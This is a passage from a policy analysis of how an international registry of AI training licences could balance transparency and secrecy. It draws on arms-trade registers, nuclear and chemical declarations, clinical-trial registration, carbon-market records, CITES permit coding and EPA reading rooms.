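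Opening the record to everyone would add readers who might harm Marlpit without doing much to improve State B's chances of catching State A. For the sites and the cap, Coe and Vaynman's argument therefore favours sharing the information with the other parties to an agreement but not with the general public. Publicity could still help a state commit itself in a way that private exchange does not. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts games in which a state tries to convince a rival that it would not abuse a decisive lead. One signal it considers is "tying hands", which means ensuring that the state would suffer for breaking a promise. A government would be more embarrassed to let a company exceed a published cap than one filed privately, but only if someone could tell that the company had exceeded it.

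Measuring compute may be the easier part of checking a rival's progress. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) judges that research into proving how much compute a training run used would probably not advance the most capable systems. Inspectors inside the data centres, however, could learn about the hardware and its weaknesses.

### The cost of watching

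Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, quantifies how much monitoring two states would accept. In the model, a leading state and a follower six months behind agree to pause development, but either might secretly restart. With illustrative payoffs, each state gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time.

A cheat who is caught in time ends up in the race and gets 1.0, while one who isn't gets 3.2. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile when the probability of being caught in time reaches about 32%, because its expected payoff is then about 2.5 (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2), the same as complying. At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to catch a cheating follower before the follower draws level. A 32% chance of catching it in that time requires monitoring that would detect a violation at an average rate of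 0.032 times a month. Each state gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with racing, which would cover a rate of up to 0.056 at Gan's assumed cost of monitoring.

Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the less time a follower that secretly restarted would need to reach the leader's level. After 24 months the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up, and monitoring would have to be about twice as intense as at the start. In the example, the required monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring would extend this limit to 31.8 months.

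A shared registry might reduce the burden of inspection, since inspectors with a list of licensed runs and sites could concentrate on looking for unlisted ones. Nobody has estimated by how much. The registry could also help the other side respond sooner to cheating, but it would not shrink the advantage of cheating first, which *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats as a key test of whether an agreement limiting AI will last.

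Gan counts the money and effort spent on monitoring but not the harm from the secrets it exposes. If that harm were as large for each state as the money and effort, the most monitoring either state would accept would fall from 0.056 to 0.028. That is below the 0.032 needed on the first day, so the two states would never begin the pause.

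## What do states report when a register is public, and when it is not?

Governments have long faced the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe when they share information about weapons and dangerous materials, because detail that reassures a rival can also help it do harm. They have responded with registers that differ in who can read them. Anyone can search the UN's list of arms transfers. Nuclear declarations go to inspectors, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, shares its data only among members. The treaties on the arms trade and on biological weapons let each state choose whether to make its report public.

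The closed registers can obtain finer detail than the open ones, most clearly where the law compels states to file and inspectors can visit. Where nobody inspects, closing a register also removes the chance that outsiders will find mistakes. The cases differ in many ways besides secrecy, so comparing them can't isolate its effect.

### Two entries for every sale

The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991. Each year the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, asks all member states to report by 31 May what they exported and imported in the previous calendar year, in seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles and their launchers. It also asks about transfers of small arms, such as rifles and machine guns, and states may add figures on their own forces and domestic purchases.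 Reporting is voluntary, though the General Assembly called for universal participation in a December 2025 resolution (UNODA, 2026).

Every sale should appear in the register twice, so one state's report can be checked against another's. If State A sells 40 tanks to State B, State A should list 40 tanks exported and State B 40 imported. If State B lists only 25, some tanks may have left port in December and arrived in January, or State B may classify some of them as armoured vehicles. State A may have counted the tanks it licensed instead of those it shipped, or one of the two may be hiding something. An analyst could not tell from the mismatch alone who is wrong, but would know what to ask.

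The check works only when both sides file. UNODA says that 175 states have reported at least once, but far fewer report in any one year. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) gives two UN figures for each year, which add up to 65 reports on transfers in 2021, 79 for 2022, 72 for 2023, 76 for 2024 and 72 so far for 2025. The 2025 total equals 37% of the UN's 193 members.

The share of states that report understates how much of the global arms trade the register covers. UNODA estimates that it captures about 90% of the trade by volume, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. Buyers probably report less of the trade than sellers do. If the buyers who report accounted for 37% of purchases, only about a third of the trade would be reported by both buyer and seller.

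Participation has depended partly on how easy it is to file. Since 2021, the standard reporting form for the separate Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) has had a box that states can tick to have their report sent to the UN register as well. States allowed this for 41 of the 70 treaty reports on 2025. Stohl and Bramlett (2025), in *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*, credit the box, along with extra UN training and outreach, with helping to raise the number of UN reports after 2020. A training-licence scheme could similarly have an issuer fill in one record, and software would then send each group of readers the fields it may see.

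### A treaty that lets each state choose

The Arms Trade Treaty, which entered into force in 2014, requires its parties to report their arms exports and imports, including small arms, every year. A party can let the treaty's secretariat post its report publicly or restrict it to the other parties. It can also leave commercially sensitive or national-security information out of a published report.

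Tom Nijs, a policy officer at the secretariat, gives the yearly figures in the first five columns below. The last column is calculated from them and is approximate.

| Year of transfers | Reports due | Filed | Share of due reports filed | Share of filed reports kept private | Public reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 53 | 87% | 8% | 49 |
| 2016 | 75 | 59 | 79% | 12% | 52 |
| 2017 | 89 | 67 | 75% | 15% | 57 |
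| 2018 | 92 | 72 | 78% | 22% | 56 |
| 2019 | 97 | 75 | 77% | 29% | 53 |
| 2020 | 105 | 79 | 75% | 35% | 51 |
| 2021 | 110 | 80 | 73% | 34% | 53 |
| 2022 | 110 | 80 | 73% | 33% | 54 |
| 2023 | 112 | 81 | 72% | 30% | 57 |
| 2024 | 113 | 78 | 69% | 31% | 54 |
| 2025 | 115 | 70 | 61% | 30% | 49 |

The figure for 2025 will rise, because Nijs counted the reports in August 2026, less than three months after the deadline. At the same point a year earlier, 64% of the reports for 2024 had arrived, and the share has since reached 69%.

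The number of public reports has stayed between 49 and 57 throughout the period, while the number of states required to report has almost doubled. Nearly all the growth has been in private reports. The private option has added about 20 reports a year under the treaty that other governments can read if the states using it would otherwise have filed nothing, but it has deprived the public of the same number if those states would otherwise have published.

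The option to report privately under the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) has probably drawn reports from some states that would otherwise have filed nothing, and led others to stop reporting publicly. According to the Stimson Center's *Private ATT Reporting* (2025), 42 states had filed at least one private annual report by August 2025. Fifteen of them had filed only private reports, so they are the most likely to have filed nothing without the option. At least seven had switched from consistently public to private reporting, at least three had switched the other way, and another seventeen had alternated with no visible pattern.

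Some governments keep their treaty report private but report publicly to the UN register for the same year. Stohl and Bramlett found ten that did so for 2024: Albania, Brazil, China, Cyprus, Latvia, Lithuania, Mauritius, Paraguay, Senegal and Slovakia. A few may have done so by ticking the box for the UN register on their private treaty form. Brazil published its exports and imports of both major weapons and small arms, so its private report may contain little more. Cyprus told the UN that it had nothing to report. China published only its exports of major weapons, while the treaty also requires states to report imports and small arms. China's private report may therefore contain much more than its public one, but only other parties to the treaty can read it.

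States rarely explain why they report publicly or privately. When the Stimson Center and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute surveyed them, some cited worries about sensitive information, security, or obligations under another agreement, and others said they had reported privately by mistake. *Transparency and reporting and use of information*, from the British diplomatic forum Wilton Park, adds political sensitivities and the burden of the work as reasons states do not report at all. The mistakes suggest that the default setting on a form matters. If an AI regulator's software marked every field as restricted until an official changed it, some fields would stay restricted for no reason.

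### What the public reports leave out

The ATT Monitor, a research project that studies these reports, checks whether each state publishes its report, breaks the figures down by type of weapon, names its trading partners, says whether the figures are for licences or deliveries, and gives the number or value of the items. In the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026), a machine transcript of a press event, the project's Alexandra Marksteiner said that 26 states had met all five criteria for 2024. That was 23% of those due to report, the lowest share so far, compared with almost half in 2015.

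Because a private report automatically fails the first test, the decline reflects both growing secrecy and less detailed public reports. About half of the 50 or so states that published reports for 2024 met the standard, so publication doesn't guarantee a usable entry. Iceland, for instance, gives the number of items but not where they came from or went.

Of the 50 public reports that Stohl and Bramlett examined, 15 acknowledged withholding something. Poland omitted its donations to Ukraine. Sweden gave the quantity of several major weapons it exported but classified their value, while Australia gave the value of armed drones sent to Ukraine but classified the quantity. The public still learns more from partial entries like these than from a private report. The states that designed the treaty's form had included financial value as an option so that governments could protect a sensitive quantity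 without leaving the entry blank.

Publishing Marlpit's compute cap as a range would be a partial entry of this kind. Stohl and Bramlett also want the treaty's secretariat to publish anonymised totals from the private reports. That would work less well for AI, because if State A had licensed only Marlpit and one other developer, each could subtract its own cap from the national total and learn the other's.

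Public reports let outsiders find errors. The Small Arms Survey estimated that the United Kingdom was the world's tenth-largest importer of small arms by value in the late 2010s, yet the country reported no arms imports to the treaty for 2015 to 2021. It began to list major weapons in its report on 2022 and small arms in its report on 2024. Stohl and Bramlett also found that Japan and the Dominican Republic said they had used the standard weapon definitions when their tables suggested otherwise. None of these states had to correct their entries.

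Matching exporters' reports with importers' reports is harder. In the public reports on 2024, the ATT Monitor counted about 500,000 major weapons exported and 30,000 imported, so importers' entries could confirm at most 6% of the exports. For small arms, it counted 1.8 million exported and 600,000 imported, so they could confirm at most a third. Marksteiner explained that many of the largest importers have not joined the treaty. Some exporters also report licences while their customers report deliveries, and the quantities licensed are sometimes higher than those delivered.

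### An exchange that outsiders cannot grade

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, has 42 members, including the United States and Russia. Under its founding document, the Initial Elements, members tell each other every six months which major weapons they have delivered to countries outside the group. They give the quantity, the recipient and, except for missiles, the model and type. The weapon categories are based on those of the UN register. Members also report certain refusals to license exports of dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses.

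On paper, the exchange covers more than the UN register, which does not collect refusals. Under the founding document, everything members exchange is a privileged diplomatic communication, including their discussions of it. The group publishes its control lists, its guidelines and short statements after its annual meetings, but none of the transfer data. Outsiders cannot check how well members comply, because they cannot count the members that filed, see how many fields they completed, or compare an entry with another source.

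Members can't check a seller's report against the buyer's within the exchange, because they report only deliveries to non-members, and non-members file nothing there. They would have to look for the buyer's report in the UN register or in their own intelligence. Apart from that intelligence, members have no way to catch errors that the public doesn't also have, despite the exchange's secrecy.

Refusals are a better argument for a closed channel. If State A refused Tallow AI a training licence, other issuers would want to know before Tallow applied to them. But publishing the refusal could damage Tallow even if its application had only been incomplete. A notice to other issuers, with the reason for the refusal, would protect against companies shopping around for a lenient regulator, and the public might need only a yearly count of refusals.

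### Secret declarations and the inspectors who check them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) obtains much more detailed information. Under the model agreement for Non-Proliferation Treaty members without nuclear weapons, a government accounts for its nuclear material plant by plant and reports changes to its stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened. All but a few of these states have such agreements in force.

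The agreement requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Only staff who need the information may have it, and the agency may give its governing board only what the board needs to do its job. It can publish summary figures on a state's nuclear material if the board decides to and the states concerned agree. When a government considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study the documents in that country without taking a copy away. Each year the agency publishes its conclusions, including the number of states for which it found no sign that material had left peaceful use.

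An AI regulator could treat a developer's safety case in much the same way. Foreign inspectors might read it at State A's offices and publish only whether it supported the licence. Their conclusion would be credible only if they had access to the site as well as the file.

In 1992 North Korea declared to the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors' samples pointed to several occasions, and the dispute became an international crisis. Nobody could have found the discrepancy by reading the declaration alone. In Iraq, however, inspectors regularly checked the material that the government had declared but missed a large, undeclared weapons programme, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War.

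Chemical declarations have more readers. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declare any chemical weapons they hold and the industrial plants that make or use certain chemicals. The convention's confidentiality annex lets a state classify what it submits, and staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) handle it under three grades, the highest being "highly protected". But the annex also provides for members to routinely receive one another's declarations so that they can judge compliance. This is close to a permissioned registry with inspectors added.

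Those inspectors have caught serious errors, though slowly. After Syria joined in 2013, it amended its declaration many times, and for about a decade OPCW staff reported that they could not consider it accurate and complete. Libya declared its chemical weapons in 2004, and inspectors checked the stock it had listed, but more weapons were disclosed only by the officials who took over after the government fell in 2011. In routine trade, exporters' and importers' yearly totals for the same chemical often disagree, partly because countries apply different rules to mixtures, so keeping reports confidential does not prevent the mismatches found in the arms registers.

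The best-known leaks from the IAEA and the OPCW have involved material other than states' declarations. In 2012 hackers copied data from an old IAEA server and published experts' contact details. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers whom it had caught with equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked beside its headquarters. In 2019 internal papers from an OPCW investigation in Syria appeared online. The IAEA's restricted reports on Iran go to many governments and regularly reach journalists within hours. The declarations behind those reports go to far fewer people and seem to have leaked less, although a government that obtained them secretly would have no reason to say so.

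### Biological reports with no inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its parties agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks and vaccine plants. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's official web portal, *CBM Report Submissions*, lets the public open a state's report only if that state has agreed.

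The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025) counts a record 113 reports under the convention in 2024, up from 105 in 2023 and 17 in 1987. The convention has nearly 190 parties, so about six in ten reported, a share close to the Arms Trade Treaty's and well above the UN register's. Both treaties let states report privately and the UN register does not, which mildly supports the idea that privacy encourages reporting. But the treaties also put states under more pressure to file than a voluntary register does, and a UN member with almost no arms trade may see little point in reporting that.

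The quality of the biological reports is doubtful. *BWC confidence building measures*, which drew on interviews with 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations, found that missing reports, worries about accuracy and completeness, a shortage of analysis and restricted access had limited the reports' value. Restricted access makes the shortage of analysis worse, because the convention has no body responsible for checking what states send, and researchers who might do it for free can't open the restricted files.

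The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from the beginning while running a vast secret programme to make biological weapons. Other governments learned about it from a defector in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged it in 1992. Public access to the Soviet reports would probably not have exposed the programme, because the reports left it out, but it might have given scientists who knew the laboratories specific claims to contradict.

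### Do states disclose more to a body that can keep secrets?

Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Secrets in Global Governance*, argue that secrecy can help enforce international rules. Governments and companies that know about a violation often stay silent because proving it would harm them. A satellite photograph of a hidden plant may show a rival how good the satellite is, and a company that complains about a competitor's illegal subsidy may have to disclose its own accounts. Governments and companies have less to fear if an international body can receive their evidence in confidence, analyse it and act on it. The theory therefore predicts that they will disclose more once a body has a trustworthy system for protecting what they share, and that cooperation will improve as a result.

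Carnegie and Carson's book opens with the wars in the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. Prosecutors needed satellite images or intercepted messages to find mass graves and establish who had given orders, and often only national intelligence agencies had them. The book also covers foreign investment, nuclear proliferation and trade disputes, including the one over subsidies to aircraft makers. In a journal article from the same project, they compiled data on intelligence that states had given the IAEA. They found that the agency received more after it strengthened its protections, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

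The nuclear finding is the most relevant to AI, but its timing makes it hard to interpret. The IAEA changed its practices in the early 1990s, soon after its failure in Iraq and the end of the Cold War. Both events could have made governments more willing to share intelligence, whatever the safeguards. The study also identifies a drawback of secret evidence. A state that supplies it chooses which violations the organisation hears about, and so gains influence over the organisation.

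Critics can also object that closed files protect false claims as well as true ones. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the IAEA documents that purported to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. Within weeks, the agency told the UN Security Council that they were not authentic. It detected the forgery without help from the public, but it had expert staff and a director willing to contradict a powerful member in public. A small registry office that only stored what governments sent it would have had neither the means to detect the forgery nor the standing to challenge it.

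Carnegie and Carson's argument also concerns a different kind of information from most of a licence record. They explain why State B might share satellite evidence of an unlicensed run in State A if the evidence stays confidential, since disclosing it more widely would expose State B's methods. They don't claim that governments describe their own routine decisions more honestly in confidence. Their argument supports a confidential channel alongside the registry for reporting violations, with staff who can investigate. It is somewhat relevant to the compute cap, which resembles the company accounts in a trade dispute, but has very little relevance to the holder's name or the licence's status.

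### The cases side by side

| Register | Who can read it | How many report | How much detail | Who finds errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN arms register | Anyone | 72 states so far for 2025 | Weapon type, number and partner, with gaps | Researchers, where both sides file |
| Arms Trade Treaty, public reports | Anyone | About 49 so far for 2025 | About half met the ATT Monitor's standard for 2024 | Researchers, who cannot force a correction |
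| Arms Trade Treaty, private reports | Other parties | About 21 so far for 2025 | Unknown to outsiders | Other parties, if they look |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 members | Not published | Model as well as number and recipient, on paper | Unknown |
| IAEA declarations | Agency staff, and the board as needed | Nearly all states that must file | Material at each plant, with monthly changes | Inspectors, mainly at declared sites |
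| Chemical declarations | OPCW staff and other members | Nearly all parties have filed a first declaration | Stocks, plants and listed chemicals | Inspectors, sometimes after many years |
| Biological reports | Other parties, or anyone if the state agrees | 113 in 2024 | Laboratories, defence work and outbreaks; experts doubt completeness | No official body |

The two systems with inspectors have the best filing rates and the most detail. They also impose binding duties, and a state that fails to file can face questions from an agency whose verdict other governments take seriously. Secrecy probably made those duties easier to accept, since few governments would have agreed to publish the inventory of every nuclear plant. The Wassenaar exchange and the restricted biological reports are also secret but have no inspectors, and their public record does not show that they are more accurate than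 the open registers.

### What changes when the issuer writes the entry

In all of these registers, governments declare things, such as tanks, that exist and work whether or not they are listed. A training licence would be different if operators checked the registry as they should, because Fennick would refuse to supply Marlpit until State A's regulator had entered TL-0417. Marlpit would press for the entry, and the regulator could not grant a usable licence without recording it. Low participation in the arms registers is therefore a poor guide to how complete a licence registry would be within the countries that joined, though a government could still exempt a military training run or order its own operators not to check.

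The entry would also be accurate in a narrower sense than a declaration, because it would state only what State A had permitted. It would remain correct if Marlpit used half the cap or twice the cap. Germany similarly notes that the licences listed in its arms reports set maximum quantities and can last for more than a year. For this reason, researchers ask states to say whether a figure describes a licence or a delivery. The specimen record has no field for the compute Marlpit used, so outsiders could not compare it with the compute permitted, however open the registry was.

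State B could make part of that comparison. Osier Data would supply its share of the compute from State B, under a licence that State A had issued. If State B required Osier to report what it had supplied, each government would have its own record of the transaction, like the seller's and the buyer's entries for a shipment of tanks. The governments could compare their records without publishing them. They could not check Fennick's share this way, because Fennick, its data centre and the issuer are all in State A.

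## How have permit and trial registers protected sensitive entries?

An issuer would enter a training licence before the run began, so the registry would resemble a register of permits or clinical trials more than a list of past arms sales. Authorities that run such registers have had to protect trade secrets, dangerous sites and the permits themselves. Some delay publishing certain fields or whole entries. Others replace a sensitive number with a code, or let people read a document without copying it. The United States keeps its register of laboratories holding dangerous pathogens entirely closed to the public. Authorities adopted most of these protections before anyone had suffered the harm they guard against, so the cases are better evidence of how much outsiders can still check under each method than of how much danger it removes.

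### Registering a drug trial before it begins

Clinical trials are the closest match to training runs. A trial is expensive private research, and anyone who learns of it early learns something about a future product. In 2004 it emerged that companies had not disclosed data on the harms of certain antidepressants in children, and New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). A company could publish only its favourable trials, and without a list of the trials it had started, outsiders could not tell that any were missing.

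The medical journals responded with their own rule. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) explained it on behalf of a committee of editors that included those of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Their journals would consider a trial for publication only if its sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it, had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule covered trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September to register. The register had to be free for anyone to search. The editors had no legal power, but companies had a reason to comply because they need published trials to persuade doctors.

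Each entry had 20 fields, drawn up at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting. The editors exempted phase 1 trials, the small early tests of a drug's toxicity and how the body absorbs and removes it. They also let each journal decide whether to require registration of other exploratory trials, because they accepted that compulsory registration might slow innovation there.

Drug companies objected to the automatic publication of five of the 20 fields:

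- the official scientific title, which names the treatment, the condition and the outcome
- the treatment under test
- the target number of participants
- the primary outcome, meaning the main result that the trial will measure
- the key secondary outcomes

A rival could work out from the five fields which compound a company was backing, how much it had committed to it and what would count as success. According to *Clinical Trial Registration* (Krleža-Jerić, 2005), the companies proposed to publish the fields late for some trials, or to place them in escrow, where only the WHO or the editors considering a manuscript could see them.

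She replied that an entry without the five fields would tell the public almost nothing. It would still give a brief title, the condition, the main criteria for taking part, the type of study and whether the trial was recruiting, which might be enough to find volunteers but not to understand the trial. Somebody would also have to approve each exemption and decide when it ended. And if companies hid their plans, several teams might test the same substance at once and expose volunteers to a danger that one team had already found.

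Two GSK executives, Rockhold and Krall (2006), responded in *Clinical Trials Registration* that early disclosure could undermine the development of medicines, but that companies would delay disclosing a field only in exceptional cases. GSK would hold back one field in some exploratory trials, with approval from Krall, its chief medical officer. They answered the objection about who would approve exemptions by having the company approve its own. They considered an escrow system unnecessary for so few cases and suggested reviewing the practice after 12 to 18 months. In May 2006 the WHO called for sponsors to disclose all 20 fields at registration.

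### Did registration hurt the companies?

Companies also protected fields by filling them with uninformative text. De Angelis and colleagues found entries on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, that gave "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name, which American law required. The editors warned that they would treat such entries as incomplete. As the deadline approached, many sponsors updated their records, and the number of trials on the register rose from about 13,000 in May 2005 to nearly 23,000 in October.

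A later survey of several registers, *Compliance of clinical trial registries with the World Health Organization minimum data set*, found that only 68% of records gave an adequate name for the treatment. It used a stricter definition than an earlier study of ClinicalTrials.gov, which had put the figure at 90% for companies and 100% for other sponsors. It also found that industry-run registers were more complete on trial methods than the others, which is surprising given the companies' fears about those fields.

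Some researchers disagreed with the editors. In *Do trialists endorse clinical trial registration?*, a survey of people who run trials, 53% opposed any delay in disclosing the five fields, and 31% accepted a delay where a field was commercially sensitive. Most who accepted a delay wanted it to end when the trial finished or when regulators approved the drug.

I know of no documented case in which a rival used a registered plan to beat the company that filed it. Economists have found that drug companies sometimes abandon a project after a rival's similar drug fails, but those companies are reacting to results, not to registered plans. Companies have continued to run many trials in the two decades since the registration rule, but this doesn't rule out harm, because nobody can count the projects they decided not to start.

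The benefit of publishing the fields at the start is easier to demonstrate. Once a company has named its primary outcome, it cannot quietly replace it with a more flattering one when the results arrive. COMPare, a project at Oxford University, checked 67 trials in leading journals against their registered or published plans and found that only nine had reported exactly the outcomes in those plans. Companies had wanted to hide most of the fields published at the start.

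Publishing a training licence carries the same commercial risk as publishing a drug trial, but the AI developer has less protection. A drug company usually has a patent on its compound before the trial begins, so a rival who reads the entry can't simply copy the drug. Marlpit would have no comparable right over its plan to train a larger model. Drug companies also benefit from publicity because it helps patients and doctors find the trial, whereas a training run needs no volunteers.

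### From chosen delays to fixed ones

The EU's register is even closer to a licensing scheme. A sponsor needs a decision from the authorities of each country where it wants to run a trial, and they use the register to assess the application and record the decision. EU law makes the register public, except where confidentiality is justified to protect personal data, commercially confidential information or governments' discussions of an application, or to ensure effective supervision of trials.

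The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which runs the database, at first let sponsors ask to delay publication. EMA's *Appendix, on disclosure rules* (2015) sorted trials into three categories and let sponsors delay some documents for up to seven years after the end of an early trial, such as phase 1, and up to five years after a phase 2 or 3 trial. National authorities checked that the sponsor had picked the right category. EMA chose five years because it was half of the roughly ten years it takes on average to develop a medicine. It allowed seven for early trials because they start sooner and are usually shorter.

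EMA also needed a publication date that did not depend on the drug's success. Companies drop about 80% of the medicines that enter human trials, so delaying publication until approval would have kept most of the research hidden permanently.

The database opened in January 2022, and by October 2023 EMA had decided to remove the option to delay publication. EMA's *Revised CTIS Transparency Rules* (2023) gives mainly practical reasons. The delay function was complicated, and users were unsure how to apply it. The system also published so many documents that sponsors spent a great deal of effort redacting them, and the heavily redacted versions were of little use to patients. EMA decided to publish fewer documents, most of them sooner, with timing based on the type of trial. The new rules took effect on 18 June 2024.

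| Information | Early trials in adults only, such as phase 1 | Phase 2, phase 3 and later trials |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor, condition, trial sites | At the first country's decision | At the first country's decision |
| Most other details of the design | 30 months after the trial ends | At the first country's decision |
| Protocol (the full plan of the trial) | 30 months after the trial ends | At the first country's decision |
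| Start, halts and end | When the sponsor reports them | When the sponsor reports them |
| Serious breaches and urgent safety measures | 30 months after the trial ends, if the authorities have assessed them | After the authorities have assessed them |
| Suspension or withdrawal of permission | When an authority orders it | When an authority orders it |
| Authorities' assessment and inspection reports | Never | Never |

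Trials that combine phases 1 and 2 fall in the last column, except that EMA withholds their doses and treatment length for 30 months.

The public learns at once that an authority has suspended a phase 1 trial, even while the drug's dose is still secret. It never sees the assessors' reports, so it cannot judge how carefully they examined the plan. EMA publishes refusals but not applications that sponsors withdraw before a decision, so a sponsor that expects a refusal can withdraw and leave no public trace.

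The 2015 rules also let governments publish information early in exceptional cases. Their example was the 2006 trial of TGN1412 in London, in which six healthy volunteers suffered organ failure within hours. The 2023 rules still allow this.

Some documents became harder to find after the reform. EMA's *CTIS Bitesize Talk* (2024) explains that for applications submitted before 18 June 2024, the new website shows the data fields but no documents, not even those the old site had published. A sponsor's later changes to a trial can trigger the release of its documents. EMA's *Faster access to clinical trial information in Europe* reports that the public could search about 4,000 trials at the launch.

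It is too early to say whether the shorter, fixed delay has discouraged early trials in the EU. A licensing authority could also tie its delay to the pace of the industry, but it could not use the same number. A thirty-month delay after Marlpit's run ends would last until December 2029, whereas half of the seven months between the start of its training and its likely release is three and a half months.

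### Carbon trades, three years late

Power stations, factories and airlines in the EU's emissions-trading system must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. They hold and trade these allowances through accounts in an electronic registry, and a central transaction log checks and records each transfer. Anyone can look up how much a given plant emitted in a year and how many allowances it handed over. But the log shows transfers between named accounts only about three years after they happen, a delay that was originally five years.

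The delay protects companies' trading positions. A power company that agrees to sell electricity next year will often buy allowances now to cover the emissions. A trader who saw the purchases could estimate how much electricity the company had sold in advance and how many allowances it still needed, and raise the price before the company finished buying. After three years the company has used the allowances, and the information is of little use to traders.

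Recent transfers were never public, so no earlier period shows how often traders would have exploited them. But the market does react to registry data. In April 2006 several governments released their plants' emissions for the previous year, which were lower than traders had expected, and the price of an allowance fell by about half within days. Those were yearly totals, not individual trades, but the episode makes the companies' worry plausible.

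Researchers have used old transfer records from the EU carbon market registry to study who trades with whom, but the records are published too late to help stop a fraud in progress. In 2008 and 2009, criminals bought carbon allowances free of value-added tax in one country, sold them with the tax added in another, and disappeared with the money. Europol estimated the loss at about €5 billion. Because the registry published transfers after a five-year delay, the public could not read the 2009 records until years after police had uncovered the scheme.

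Secrecy also hindered a victim of theft. In November 2010, thieves took 1.6 million emission allowances from the Romanian account of Holcim, a cement company. Holcim asked the European Commission to help trace and recover them, but the Commission treated the account data as confidential, and the EU courts later rejected Holcim's claim for compensation. The police and national authorities could still get the data. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/1122* (2019) requires the registry to keep records of its account holders and processes for five years after an account closes.

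This kind of delay would suit training licences poorly, because operators have to read a licence before the run and the public would learn of a withdrawal years late. It would better suit operators' reports of the compute they had supplied. Like transfers, these reports would be most revealing during the run, and outsiders could still use them afterwards to check whether the developer had stayed under its cap.

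### Wildlife permits with coded numbers

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES) requires permits for international shipments of protected animals and plants, and of products made from them. Governments report these shipments each year to a public database that goes back to 1975. The database held 25 million records by 2023 and was growing by more than 1.5 million a year, according to the Namibian Sun's *CITES database hits 25 million trade notifications*.

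For many years the public could see only annual totals for trade in CITES-listed wildlife. A row showing that one country exported 400 crocodile skins to another might represent one shipment or 40. *Challenges of analyzing the global trade in CITES-listed wildlife* warns that researchers had mistaken these rows for individual shipments, and cites a published example. Listing each shipment would prevent this mistake, and publishing permit numbers would let researchers link related records. But governments treat the numbers as confidential, presumably because a genuine number would make a forged permit more convincing.

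The CITES Standing Committee agreed to release records of every shipment twice a year, with a code in place of each permit number, according to the notes to an early release (CITES, 2019). The database's managers produce the code with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any text into a string of characters and cannot be reversed. The same permit number always gives the same code, so if a country exports live parrots and the buyer quotes the original permit when sending them on to a third country, a researcher can follow the birds along the whole route without learning the number.

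The codes are ten characters long, each a letter or a digit, which allows 36^10 combinations, or about 3.7 × 10^15. CITES calls this more than enough. Even if all 25 million records had different permit numbers, the chance that any two shared a code would be only about 8%.

A bigger problem is that officials type permit numbers inconsistently. One country may include a hyphen that its trading partner leaves out. A person would recognise both versions as the same permit, but the hash turns them into unrelated codes. The managers could prevent some of these mismatches by removing punctuation before they calculate the code.

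A hash does not protect a number that is easy to guess. Permit numbers tend to follow a pattern, so somebody who knew the hashing method could hash every plausible number and look for matches. If a register numbered its licences in the style of TL-0417, there would be only 10,000 possibilities to try. Adding a secret key to the calculation would prevent this kind of guessing.

Criminals forged CITES permits long before the release, and I have found no evidence that coding the numbers has made forgery rarer. The coded data has clearly been useful to journalists and conservation groups, though, and Bellingcat's *CITES Trade Database*, a guide for investigators, lists several of their projects. CITES also keeps a database of seizures, including the smugglers' routes, which it opens only to governments and a group of partner enforcement agencies.

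Codes would hide much less in a registry of AI training licences. One parrot shipment among millions is hard to recognise without its permit number, but the sites and dates in a training licence would probably identify its holder even if its number were coded.

### Accident scenarios that people may read but not copy

American plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals must file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Part of the plan, the off-site consequence analysis, describes the effects of a bad accident, including how far a toxic cloud could travel and how many people live within its reach.

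The EPA intended to post the plans online in 1999. Security officials and the chemical industry objected that a terrorist could search the whole country for the plants where an attack would kill the most people. Congress passed a law that summer to keep the scenarios offline while the government studied the danger. In April 2000 the Department of Justice concluded that posting them would increase the risk of an attack. This was a prediction, because the scenarios had never been online. EDGI (2026), a network of researchers who track environmental data, still cited that assessment this year.

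Under the rules that followed, anyone can read paper copies of the scenarios in a supervised room. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public access to paper copies of off-site consequence analysis information* requires at least 50 such rooms across the country. Visitors can take notes but may not photocopy or remove the pages, according to EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*. Each visitor can read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, wherever in the country the plants are, and looser rules apply to plants near the visitor's home or workplace.

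The monthly limit provides most of the protection. It hardly affects a resident worried about a nearby plant, but one person trying to rank all of the country's nearly 12,000 plants would need about a century, and a team of 100 would need a year. The limit also hampers honest research, because a university group comparing plants nationally would face the same delays.

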